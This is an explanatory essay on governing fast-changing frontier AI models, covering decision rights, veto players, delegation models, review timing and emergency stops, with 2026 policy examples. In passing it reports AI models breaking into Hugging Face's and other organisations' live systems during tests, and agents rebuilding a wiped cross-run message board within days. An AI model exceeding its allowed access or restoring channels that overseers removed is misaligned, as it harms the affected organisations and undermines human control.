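# How institutions with many stakeholders make timely decisions about fast-changing AI systems: delegation, escalation and emergency procedures

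## What has to be decided about a fast-changing AI system, and who shares in the decision?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. The developer is the organization that trains the model and controls its release; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Developers make most of the important decisions about these systems, but outside specialists test them, governments regulate them and negotiate about them, and courts hear disputes over them. These groups work at different speeds, while the models change within weeks.

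A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question rather than advise on it. An evaluator who writes that a model is too dangerous to release is giving advice, while a board that can forbid the release holds a decision right. The board's right is a stop authority, which is the power to halt training, release or use.

### The decisions that recur

Institutions face the same five decisions with each generation of models: whether to start or continue a training run, whether to release the resulting model, whether to restrict or withdraw a model already in use, how to respond to an incident, and whether to change the thresholds at which stricter safeguards apply.

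The developer alone decides on training, usually with fewer checks than on release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires adequate safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger levels for misuse. Before developing such a model further, Google considers only whether it is protected well enough against theft and tampering. In 2026, OpenAI began checking models earlier, after one unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, showed signs of a critical level of skill at cyberattack. By 18 August, OpenAI had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier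 AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. People outside these companies, who would bear part of the risk, have no vote in these decisions.

The companies differ in who approves a model's release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, are told afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, the chief executive or their designee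 makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms, makes recommendations but cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision. Google's framework does not specify who decides, but Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases.

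Outsiders have only an advisory role, and their advice often comes late. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a risk report, it sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive more than a month after the executives have decided. OpenAI makes a looser commitment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 account of how it meets Californian and European law, says only that the company "may" seek the views of outside experts.

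The developer, which runs the servers, also normally decides whether to restrict or withdraw a model. A government can force it to do so, as the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. In either case, customers who have built products on the model can complain but have no vote. In an incident, OpenAI's teams judge how severe the event is, investigate, contain the damage and work out whether the law requires them to tell an authority. Hugging Face had no part in deciding whether OpenAI should run the tests that ended up in Hugging Face's systems.

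Thresholds attract the least attention, although they determine in advance when every other procedure starts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. In May 2026 they changed the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic made a larger change in February, when it separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it only recommends to the whole industry. The company now publishes regular reports on its models' risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. People who had relied on the earlier commitments could only read the new text.

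### The layers

Staff and executives work most closely with the system, so they see the most and can act soonest. The board above them meets at intervals. Outside evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. National regulators and security agencies can compel a company only within their own jurisdiction, and a single model usually falls under several jurisdictions. OpenAI, for example, answers for the same systems under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and, through an Irish subsidiary with its own board, under the European Union's AI Act. Courts act when somebody brings a case, and they can block a measure or restore what an agency took away. American states and EU member states pass or enforce their own rules and have to consent to common ones. International bodies mostly publish, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does. Users and the public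 can leave, protest or vote, all of which take time.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties hold the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, with no structure connecting these parties. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in finding such a gap. The companies' own documents support the claim about evaluators, since none of the arrangements above gives an outside reviewer the authority to stop a system. The claim is too strong for governments, because a state that can restrict a model has some power to stop it.

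Adding layers of oversight does not automatically increase control. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that organisations under regulatory pressure add committees and compliance functions until nobody is sure who may intervene, so warnings travel more slowly. The idea is useful, but the paper offers a conceptual argument without a test, and it concerns mainly banks, hospitals and other organisations that use AI they did not build. Whether adding a party speeds, slows or blocks a decision depends on the decision rule, meaning how many of the parties, and which ones, must agree.

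### Where the time goes

The time a decision takes divides into five intervals. Detection runs from the first sign of trouble until somebody notices it. Assessment is the time needed to work out what the sign means. Decision lasts until someone with authority chooses what to do, and execution lasts until that choice takes effect. Review is the time spent afterwards examining whether the choice was right. To prevent harm, the first four intervals must all be completed before the damage occurs, so a long delay in any one of them can make a procedure fail even if the other three are excellent.

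The incidents of 2026 involved delays in both detection and assessment. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own model tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had entered the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic detected these cases only through that deliberate search. OpenAI was slow to assess what it had detected: engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite a brief by the UN panel.

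The same paper uses Credit Suisse as an example of a failure to decide. The Swiss financial supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Carrying out a decision can take very little time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This is one of the safeguards OpenAI set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. But a fast halt helps little if the assessment before it took two months. The effect of a quick action may also not last. During the earlier incident, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had been using to communicate across test runs, and the agents built a new one within days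 of the tests restarting.

The simplest way a review can fail is by coming too late to matter. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and it does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

### The pacing problem

That one-month exception reflects how fast models succeed one another. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, whose predecessor had come out the previous November. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model with a critical level of cyber capability (*Path to Astra*). It introduced a further system for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to the dated list in its *Safety* newsroom.

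Legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many duties starting later still. If a new model came out every three months, about thirteen would come out in those forty months. Treaties vary more, though states have usually needed a disaster to bring one into force within months. They took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and another twelve to bring it into force, but after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they had a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in force by October.

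Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this mismatch the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes it as a condition in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The idea predates the current generation of AI. Marchant edited a book on it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert in 2011, covering biotechnology and nanotechnology among other fields. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who stated the idea as a law in 2009: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Downes mostly welcomed this, because slow law leaves inventors room.

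Regulators also have a good reason to wait. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes an "information problem" in which nobody knows early on whether an innovation will last or what harm it does, so a hasty rule may regulate too much, too little or the wrong thing. On this account, much of the delay comes from assessing the innovation, which calls for better information and would not be removed by a faster vote in parliament. Downes attributes the delay to the decision process itself, which calls for a shorter procedure.

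Marchant prefers soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that no court enforces. The companies' safety frameworks began as rules of this kind, and they change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which it could do because nobody outside the company had to agree. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* concedes the main weakness, which is that guidelines work best where companies gain by following them, and AI companies will sometimes lose profit by doing so.

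### Delegation, escalation and emergency measures

Institutions that cannot act quickly as a whole have long let one part act first. Delegation means giving a smaller, faster or more expert body the right to make a decision within stated limits. A city council delegates when it lets the fire chief close an unsafe building without a council vote. Escalation means passing a warning or an undecided question to someone with more authority, as when a night nurse wakes the senior doctor. An emergency measure is a temporary action taken under a shorter procedure than the normal one. For example, a health inspector closes a restaurant tonight, and the owner gets a hearing next week.

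Delegation, escalation and emergency procedures save time in different ways. Delegation shortens the decision because fewer people have to meet. Escalation connects the person who has recognised a danger with someone who has the authority to act on it. Emergency procedures postpone part of the debate until after the action, which makes the later review more important.

Delegation, escalation and emergency procedures all work better when the event or finding that triggers them is written down beforehand. For example, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its danger levels, in case a model crosses a danger level between rounds of tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a fast track through the Safety Advisory Group for severe risks that develop rapidly, but people must judge at the time whether a risk qualifies.

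### Decisions that cannot be undone

The value of a fast decision depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. A developer that pauses a training run loses time and money but can resume the run later. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. If a developer offers a model only through its own servers, it can restrict the model quickly, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

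Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, cannot be undone, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make the model work, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect without anyone having decided on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such steps exists only if someone can prevent them before they happen. Detection, assessment and decision therefore all have to come before publication, and a later review can only improve the next decision.

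Developers who favour publication argue that open weights let outsiders study and adapt a model, and that one more model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public. Google's framework allows for both considerations. Google may accept weaker protection of the weights if other models with similar capabilities are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. But the comparison with other models lets each developer justify its release by citing the previous one, and it can't justify the first release at a new level of capability. Under the framework, Google makes that judgment itself, although no regulator, court or later management could reverse the publication of the weights.

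## How many parties should have to agree before a system is released or stopped?

A law could require regulators, outside evaluators or foreign governments to agree before a developer such as Google publishes a model's weights. Each added party would protect some group against a decision that harms it, but would also take time to decide and might refuse.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how rational people would choose a constitution. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a group of N people and ask how many of them, K, should have to agree before the group acts. Each member expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a member suffers when others decide against that member's interests. They fall as K rises and reach zero when K equals N, because nobody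 consents to an uncompensated loss. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rise with K. The best rule for the member is the K that minimises the sum of the two costs.

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise slowly at first, then steeply, as more members have to agree. A group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else if one asks too much. When it needs nearly all of them, it has nobody else to turn to, so each member can demand large concessions in return for consent. In the following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching it took almost no time or effort. They see nothing special in a simple majority. The more damage a decision can do to an individual, the more agreement it should need. For example, a city may need the consent of nearly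 all neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a piece of land.

On this reasoning, publishing the weights of a dangerous model should need wider agreement than a routine update. However, Buchanan and Tullock count mainly the effort of bargaining, and with a frontier model the delay may matter more than that effort. They also assume that people choose the rule without knowing whether they will later win or lose under it, which gives everyone a reason to choose a fair one. But a developer already knows it will be asking for permission, and outsiders know they will bear part of the risk. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where one lasting coalition has a clear advantage from the start.

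### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player become more united.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains this with the "winset", the set of alternatives that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The European Union shows the effect of removing vetoes. For years, every government in its Council of Ministers held a veto in practice. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified-majority voting, which lets a large majority outvote the rest. The member states then introduced hundreds of laws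 and completed the single market within five years.

A veto player adds no further constraint if its position lies between those of two other veto players, because it will accept any change that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority is one example. Similarly, a company board that always shares the chief executive's preferences is no extra obstacle to a release, even if its signature is compulsory.

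People who share a goal can still correct one another's mistakes. Tsebelis's theory is about parties with different goals, but a panel of safety reviewers may share a goal and disagree about the facts.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, model organisations whose members share the same aim but sometimes approve a bad project or reject a good one. In a committee, all the members evaluate a project together, and it goes ahead if enough approve. In a hierarchy, the project passes up from level to level, and every level must approve. In a polyarchy, units consider the project one after another, and a single approval is enough. If each reviewer approves with probability p, a hierarchy of n reviewers approves with probability pⁿ, and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

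People deciding whether to stop an AI system can make two errors. They can stop a safe system (a false alarm) or fail to stop a dangerous one (a missed danger). Suppose five reviewers examine every model before release. Each independently objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. If one objection is enough to stop a release, a dangerous model is released only when all five reviewers miss the danger, which has probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The reviewers therefore stop about 99.8% of dangerous models. But a safe model is released only when all five clear it, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so they also stop about 41% of safe models.

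The table gives the results for each possible rule. The last two columns apply if 2% of models, or 20 in every 1,000, are dangerous.

| Objections needed to stop release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Missed dangers per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41.0% | 0.05 | 401 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 0.6 | 80 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.9% | 3.3 | 8 |
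| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.01 |

Lowering the requirement from three objections to one prevents about 3.2 missed dangers per 1,000 models and adds about 393 false alarms, so it is an improvement only if a missed danger is more than about 122 times as harmful as a false alarm. But a two-objection rule beats every other rule in the table when a missed danger is between about 27 and 567 times as harmful.

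These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 10% of models were dangerous, the break-even ratio between one objection and three would fall from 122 to about 22. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz prove that an organisation should require more approvals when more of its projects are bad or when the bad ones do more harm.

Competing developers together come close to a polyarchy, because a capability reaches the public as soon as one of them releases it. Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy of many firms in roughly this way. If five developers had equally dangerous models and each independently recognised the danger with probability 0.7, all five would hold back only 16.8% of the time. A strict procedure inside one company does little to prevent a release by another.

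### Short stops and long stops

A false alarm does more harm the longer the stop lasts. Suppose each day of wrongly stopping a safe model does the same amount of harm. With a 90-day stop, the one-objection rule is better than the three-objection rule only if a missed danger does more harm than about 11,000 days of delay, or thirty years. With a three-day stop, the threshold falls to about 367 days. One or two people should therefore be able to order a short stop that others can easily reverse, while a long stop should need more agreement. Some constitutions similarly require increasingly large majorities to renew emergency powers.

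A short stop prevents harm only if people use it to gather new evidence. If each of the five reviewers has a 0.7 chance of recognising a danger, and three must agree to extend the stop, a second vote after three days with no new evidence will still release 16.3% of dangerous models. If further tests raised each reviewer's chance to 0.9, the same voting rule would stop 99.1% of them. The first stop should therefore last at least as long as a useful test takes.

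It also matters who may order the stop. Buchanan and Tullock distinguish between a rule that lets anyone act for the group and one that gives the authority to a particular person. If any resident could order street repairs at public expense, each would order too many for their own street, so a single road commissioner would cost taxpayers less. Similarly, giving stop authority to a few named people would probably cause fewer needless stops than giving it to every employee and customer.

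### Shared blind spots and strategic votes

The five reviewers in the example judge independently, but real reviewers seldom do. The developer controls their access, so they may all see the same evidence and use the same tests. If all five relied on one test, they would all vote the same way, and under every rule in the table they would stop 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If they voted this way half the time and independently otherwise, they would miss 15% of dangerous models under the one-objection rule instead of 0.2%.

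The break-even ratio between one objection and three would still be 122, because the choice of rule matters only when the reviewers disagree. But that choice would matter half as much. A panel with this problem would gain more from a reviewer with different data or methods than from a new voting rule.

Reviewers may also vote strategically. Sah and Stiglitz show that if a reviewer approves good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time, each reviewer should follow the evidence whatever the others do. The example meets this condition. But they compare only reviewers who vote with their evidence and those who vote against it, leaving out anyone who approves regardless of the evidence.

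That omission matters because a one-objection rule can make thoughtful reviewers reluctant to object. An objection changes the result only if the other four reviewers approve, and four approvals are strong evidence of safety. If the fifth reviewer has found a problem and the other four have not, the probability that the model is dangerous is only about 0.18%. A reviewer who reasons this way will not object unless a missed danger is more than about 567 times as bad as a false alarm.

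Reviewers may also have motives unrelated to safety. One who always objects, perhaps to protect a competitor, would stop every model under the one-objection rule. Under the three-objection rule, the panel would still release about 95% of safe models and stop 92% of dangerous ones. The one-objection rule works better if one reviewer never objects, perhaps because the developer pays the fee. The other four would still stop 99% of dangerous models under that rule, but only 65% if three had to object. An easy veto therefore suits a panel whose members are more likely to be biased toward the developer than against it.

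### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

Holding reviews one after another can delay a decision more than the voting rule does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft United States order in May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. If five bodies each took the full period in turn, the total wait would be 450, 70 or 150 days respectively, compared with 90, 14 or 30 days if they all reviewed the model at the same time.

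| Length of each review | Five reviews in parallel | Five reviews in sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 70 days | 56 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 150 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 450 days | 360 days |

Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that a committee causes the least delay and a hierarchy the most. Reviewing in sequence saves work because the first objection ends the process. In the five-reviewer example, a dangerous model would go through 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one 4.1. But nearly all models are safe, so reviewing in sequence saves only about a fifth of the reviewers' effort. If each review takes 30 days, every model that passes also arrives 120 days later than it would with simultaneous reviews. A developer with a new model every three months would have the next one ready before the reviewers had finished the last.

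Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it could make sure that American systems were secure. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If each country needed 30 days, testing at the same time instead of in turn would cut the combined wait from 60 days to 30. There was a reason for the request, though, since parallel testing puts a model that may be good at breaking into computers in more hands before anyone has repaired the weaknesses it can find.

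### The case against easy vetoes

Critics of easy vetoes expect them to cause paralysis, and the arithmetic supports this. If each reviewer independently objects to one safe model in ten by mistake, ten reviewers, each with a veto, would stop 65% of safe models, and twenty would stop 88%. Governments tend to add reviewers after an accident and seldom remove them.

A party with a veto can also demand something in return for its consent. Buchanan and Tullock expect that under unanimity voters' rewards from bargaining would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". A government with a veto over a model could withhold consent until it got a trade concession or a data centre on its territory.

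The third complaint is that people lose benefits while a system is on hold. The June executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Stopping such a model to keep it from attackers also denies it to these defenders. The intelligence firm Stratfor warns that American limits on release could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. For economic systems in general, Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. Their conclusion applies poorly to a model that could do far more harm than an ordinary failed investment.

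A time limit on the veto can address much of this criticism. A veto that expires after three days gives its holder little to bargain with and delays the hospitals by three days. A larger group could also be allowed to override it, as two-thirds majorities in both houses of the United States Congress can override a president's veto. The rule would have to prevent the same person from vetoing again without new evidence, since thirty consecutive three-day vetoes would add up to 90 days.

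This answer works for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not necessarily for publishing weights, which can't be recalled if reviewers let a three-day objection lapse and later change their minds. A longer veto may be justified there, even if some reviewers use it to hold up a release to extract concessions.

### When nobody decides

The default is what happens if a body with a decision right misses its deadline, splits evenly or never meets. Veto players, the parties whose agreement is needed for a change, can preserve that default whether it is good or bad. If five bodies must all agree before a developer releases a model, any one of them can block the release, but if the same rule applies to withdrawal, any one can keep the model in use. Tsebelis makes the same point about legislation, where whether stability is desirable depends on what one thinks of the status quo.

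How a panel treats silence can matter more than how many objections it takes to stop a release. Suppose that each of the five reviewers has an even chance of missing the deadline, and that three objections stop a release. The panel stops only 24% of dangerous models if silence counts as consent, but 97% if it counts as an objection. Keeping silence as consent but letting any one reviewer veto the release would raise the 24% to 88%, which is still less than changing the default achieves. However, the veto would stop fewer safe models, 23% compared with 59% when silence counts as an objection.

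Some treaties speed up change through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. The default outcome also determines who gains from delay. A developer that may release its model if reviewers haven't decided within 30 days has a reason to answer their questions slowly, while an opponent of the release has a reason to keep asking questions if the developer must wait for approval. A fair deadline would count only the days when reviewers have the information they asked for.

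American policy in 2026 shows how a default can change while the written rule stays the same. The June order describes a voluntary framework and authorises no mandatory licence, so on paper a developer that heard nothing from the government could release its model. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. By 8 July, when Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, OpenAI had waited twelve days for approval that the order did not require.

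The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank wants Congress and the courts to limit the president's power, so it has a reason to stress the coercion. But a writer at another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached a similar view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the limited launch but said, in a statement quoted by Stratfor, that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Congress had passed no law explicitly authorizing the president to license models. The Commerce Department's action fits Tsebelis's prediction that officials or judges will make policy themselves when a political system cannot produce change.

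Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's … Licensing System* that the administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a developer may do if the 30 days end without an answer. A sensible rule could let the developer release the model at that point if it will keep the model on its own servers, where it can still restrict access, but should make it wait for an answer if it plans to publish the weights.

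## When should a large body hand decisions to a smaller one, and how does it keep control of them?

A legislature that voted on every model release would usually vote too late, and few of its members could judge the test results. It can delegate such decisions to an agency, which can hand some of the technical work to outside specialists. In economics, the body that delegates is called the principal, and the body that acts for it is called the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent usually knows more than the principal and wants something different. An agency may want to avoid blame, for example, while a testing company may want its client to hire it again.

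### What a biased expert costs

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model of this choice in 1977 and later published it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For a frontier model, 0 might mean keeping it inside the company and 1 giving everyone access. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one. An expert knows the right action but always prefers an action that is b higher, where b is the expert's bias.

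A principal who decides without the expert does best to choose 0.5, and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. An expert who decides freely always overshoots by b, so the principal loses b². *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts Holmström's proof that in this setting the principal should let the expert choose anything up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − b if b is below 0.5.

If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8. When the right action is below 0.6, the expert chooses the action it prefers, and the principal loses b², or 0.04. When the right action is above 0.6, the expert chooses 0.8. The principal would choose the same action if it knew only that the right action was above 0.6, because 0.8 is the average of the values from 0.6 to 1. In general, the expert can choose its preferred action with probability 1 − 2b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the average loss. The cases at the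 ceiling contribute 2b³/3, so the total is b² − 4b³/3.

| Expert's bias (b) | Principal decides uninformed | Full delegation | Delegation with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full delegation is better than an uninformed decision until b reaches about 0.29, and delegation with a ceiling is better until b reaches 0.5. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions under which a simple range of permitted decisions is best, and shows that they hold when the two parties' interests are close enough.

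The principal could also keep the decision and ask the expert for advice. But an expert who wants a higher number has a reason to exaggerate, and the principal knows it. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, an expert with a bias of 0.2 can credibly tell the principal only whether the right action is above or below 0.1. The principal then loses 0.061 on average, more than if the expert decided. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that delegating is better than asking for advice when the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

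Real people may give better advice than this. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker's interests matched the manager's in three situations and opposed them in a fourth, and only the worker knew which situation had arisen. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it mainly when they did not. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts, but many made the decision themselves and relied on the worker's message. Asking for advice is therefore more attractive if the expert has a conflict of interest only occasionally, unlike a developer that earns money from every release and so has one nearly all the time.

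Delay strengthens the case for delegation. If the range of possible right actions doubles in width while a large body prepares to decide, the loss from an uninformed decision quadruples to 0.333. The loss from full delegation stays at b², the square of the expert's bias, because the expert sees the right action wherever it lies. With a bias of 0.4, delegation has a loss of 0.160, which is worse than an uninformed decision before the delay (0.083) but better than one after it (0.333).

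A well-informed body can lose its advantage in the same way. Suppose it learns exactly the right action, but the situation then drifts and adds 0.01 to the expected loss each week. After four weeks, it does no better than an expert with a bias of 0.2 who acted at once. This assumes the expert's bias stays the same. If the expert is a developer that is falling behind its competitors, it may become more eager to release, so delay can increase its bias too.

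The model also assumes the expert already knows the answer, whereas Ball and Gao study experts who have to work to find it. If the expert's bias is small, the principal should forbid the choices close to the one the expert would make without studying the case. For example, a reviewer who would otherwise approve every AI model on standard conditions might have to choose between stricter and looser conditions, which gives the reviewer a reason to find out which the model needs.

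### Formal and real authority

A ceiling works only if the principal can tell whether the expert has respected it. A limit on how dangerous a model may be is much harder to check than a limit on how many customers may use it. A principal who cannot check a limit may lose control without giving up any legal power.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. The superior chooses if she learns enough, and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal, since she might pick something worse on her own. Suppose the superior learns enough in 20% of cases and the subordinate, independently, in 90%. The subordinate's choice prevails in 72% of cases, although the superior could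 overrule it every time.

Urgency further weakens a superior's control over a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show that the shorter a project's useful life, the less time the superior should spend checking it. The board of a developer that releases a new model every three months is in this position, and a regulator with 30 days to review a model is not much better off. Dividing oversight among several bodies can also weaken control, because each body gains less from a thorough check and may leave the work to the others.

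Giving up formal authority also has an advantage, because a delegate whom nobody will overrule has more reason to study the question. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may hide information that would help the superior intervene. A regulator that gains the power to overrule a developer may therefore learn less from the developer, unless the law also gives the regulator access to the evidence.

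### Inspections and complaints

A body that delegates can look for problems itself or wait for others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, members of Congress read an agency's documents, commission studies and hold hearings whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency and to complain when it goes wrong. Responding to complaints takes Congress much less work than patrolling, and it directs attention to cases somebody cares about.

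Political scientists have disagreed about how much control legislators keep when they delegate. Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994) describes some who believe that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, and others who think oversight is enough to prevent abdication. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do.

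Complaints work best when the people harmed can see the harm and it is small enough to correct afterwards. Users will notice if a model gives bad tax advice, but not if a company protects its weights poorly or uses a dangerous model internally. Because the first outside sign of either problem could be a disaster, routine inspection is worth its higher cost in those cases.

### The means of controlling a delegate

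Limits on scope most resemble the ceiling in Holmström's model. A law might let an agency suspend a model for 30 days but not ban it. Such limits need little expertise if they refer to something observable, like a number of days or whether the weights are public. A rule that lets the delegate approve only "safe" models hardly limits the delegate, who decides what is safe.

A duty to give reasons makes the delegate explain its decisions in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record made before each important decision, naming who made it and showing how they answered any objections. They also want later reviews to judge the decision rather than its outcome. Otherwise officials may avoid risky decisions, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. But a delegating body that cannot follow the evidence can check only that reasons were given, so it will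 accept a bad argument if it is well written.

Regular reports have the same weakness, and it is worse because the delegate chooses what goes into them. They are more useful if the principal can also see the underlying data or send in its own people. Some AI companies have promised similar access by allowing outside evaluators to work inside the company.

A large body can keep a veto over the decisions it delegates. This lets it stop a bad decision before it takes effect, but if it doesn't understand the case, it will usually approve whatever arrives. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the delegating body worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, because an expert who fears rejection proposes what will pass, which may not be what the evidence supports. This finding is a poor guide to decisions about publishing a model's weights, where one wrong approval is permanent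 and the developer may want publication far more than the public does.

A sunset clause ends the delegate's power on a set date unless the principal renews it. It works even when the principal knows little about the delegate's performance, because nobody has to prove that the delegate has done badly. However, renewal can become a formality. The principal can also control the delegate's budget without much expertise, but cutting the money for inspections harms the people the inspectors protect. Too small a budget can make a formal power ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework that would require a US government centre to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools.

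Dismissing the smaller body works when the larger one can tell bad work from bad luck and can find a replacement. It is hard to judge the work when accidents are rare, and hard to find a replacement when only a few organisations have the skills.

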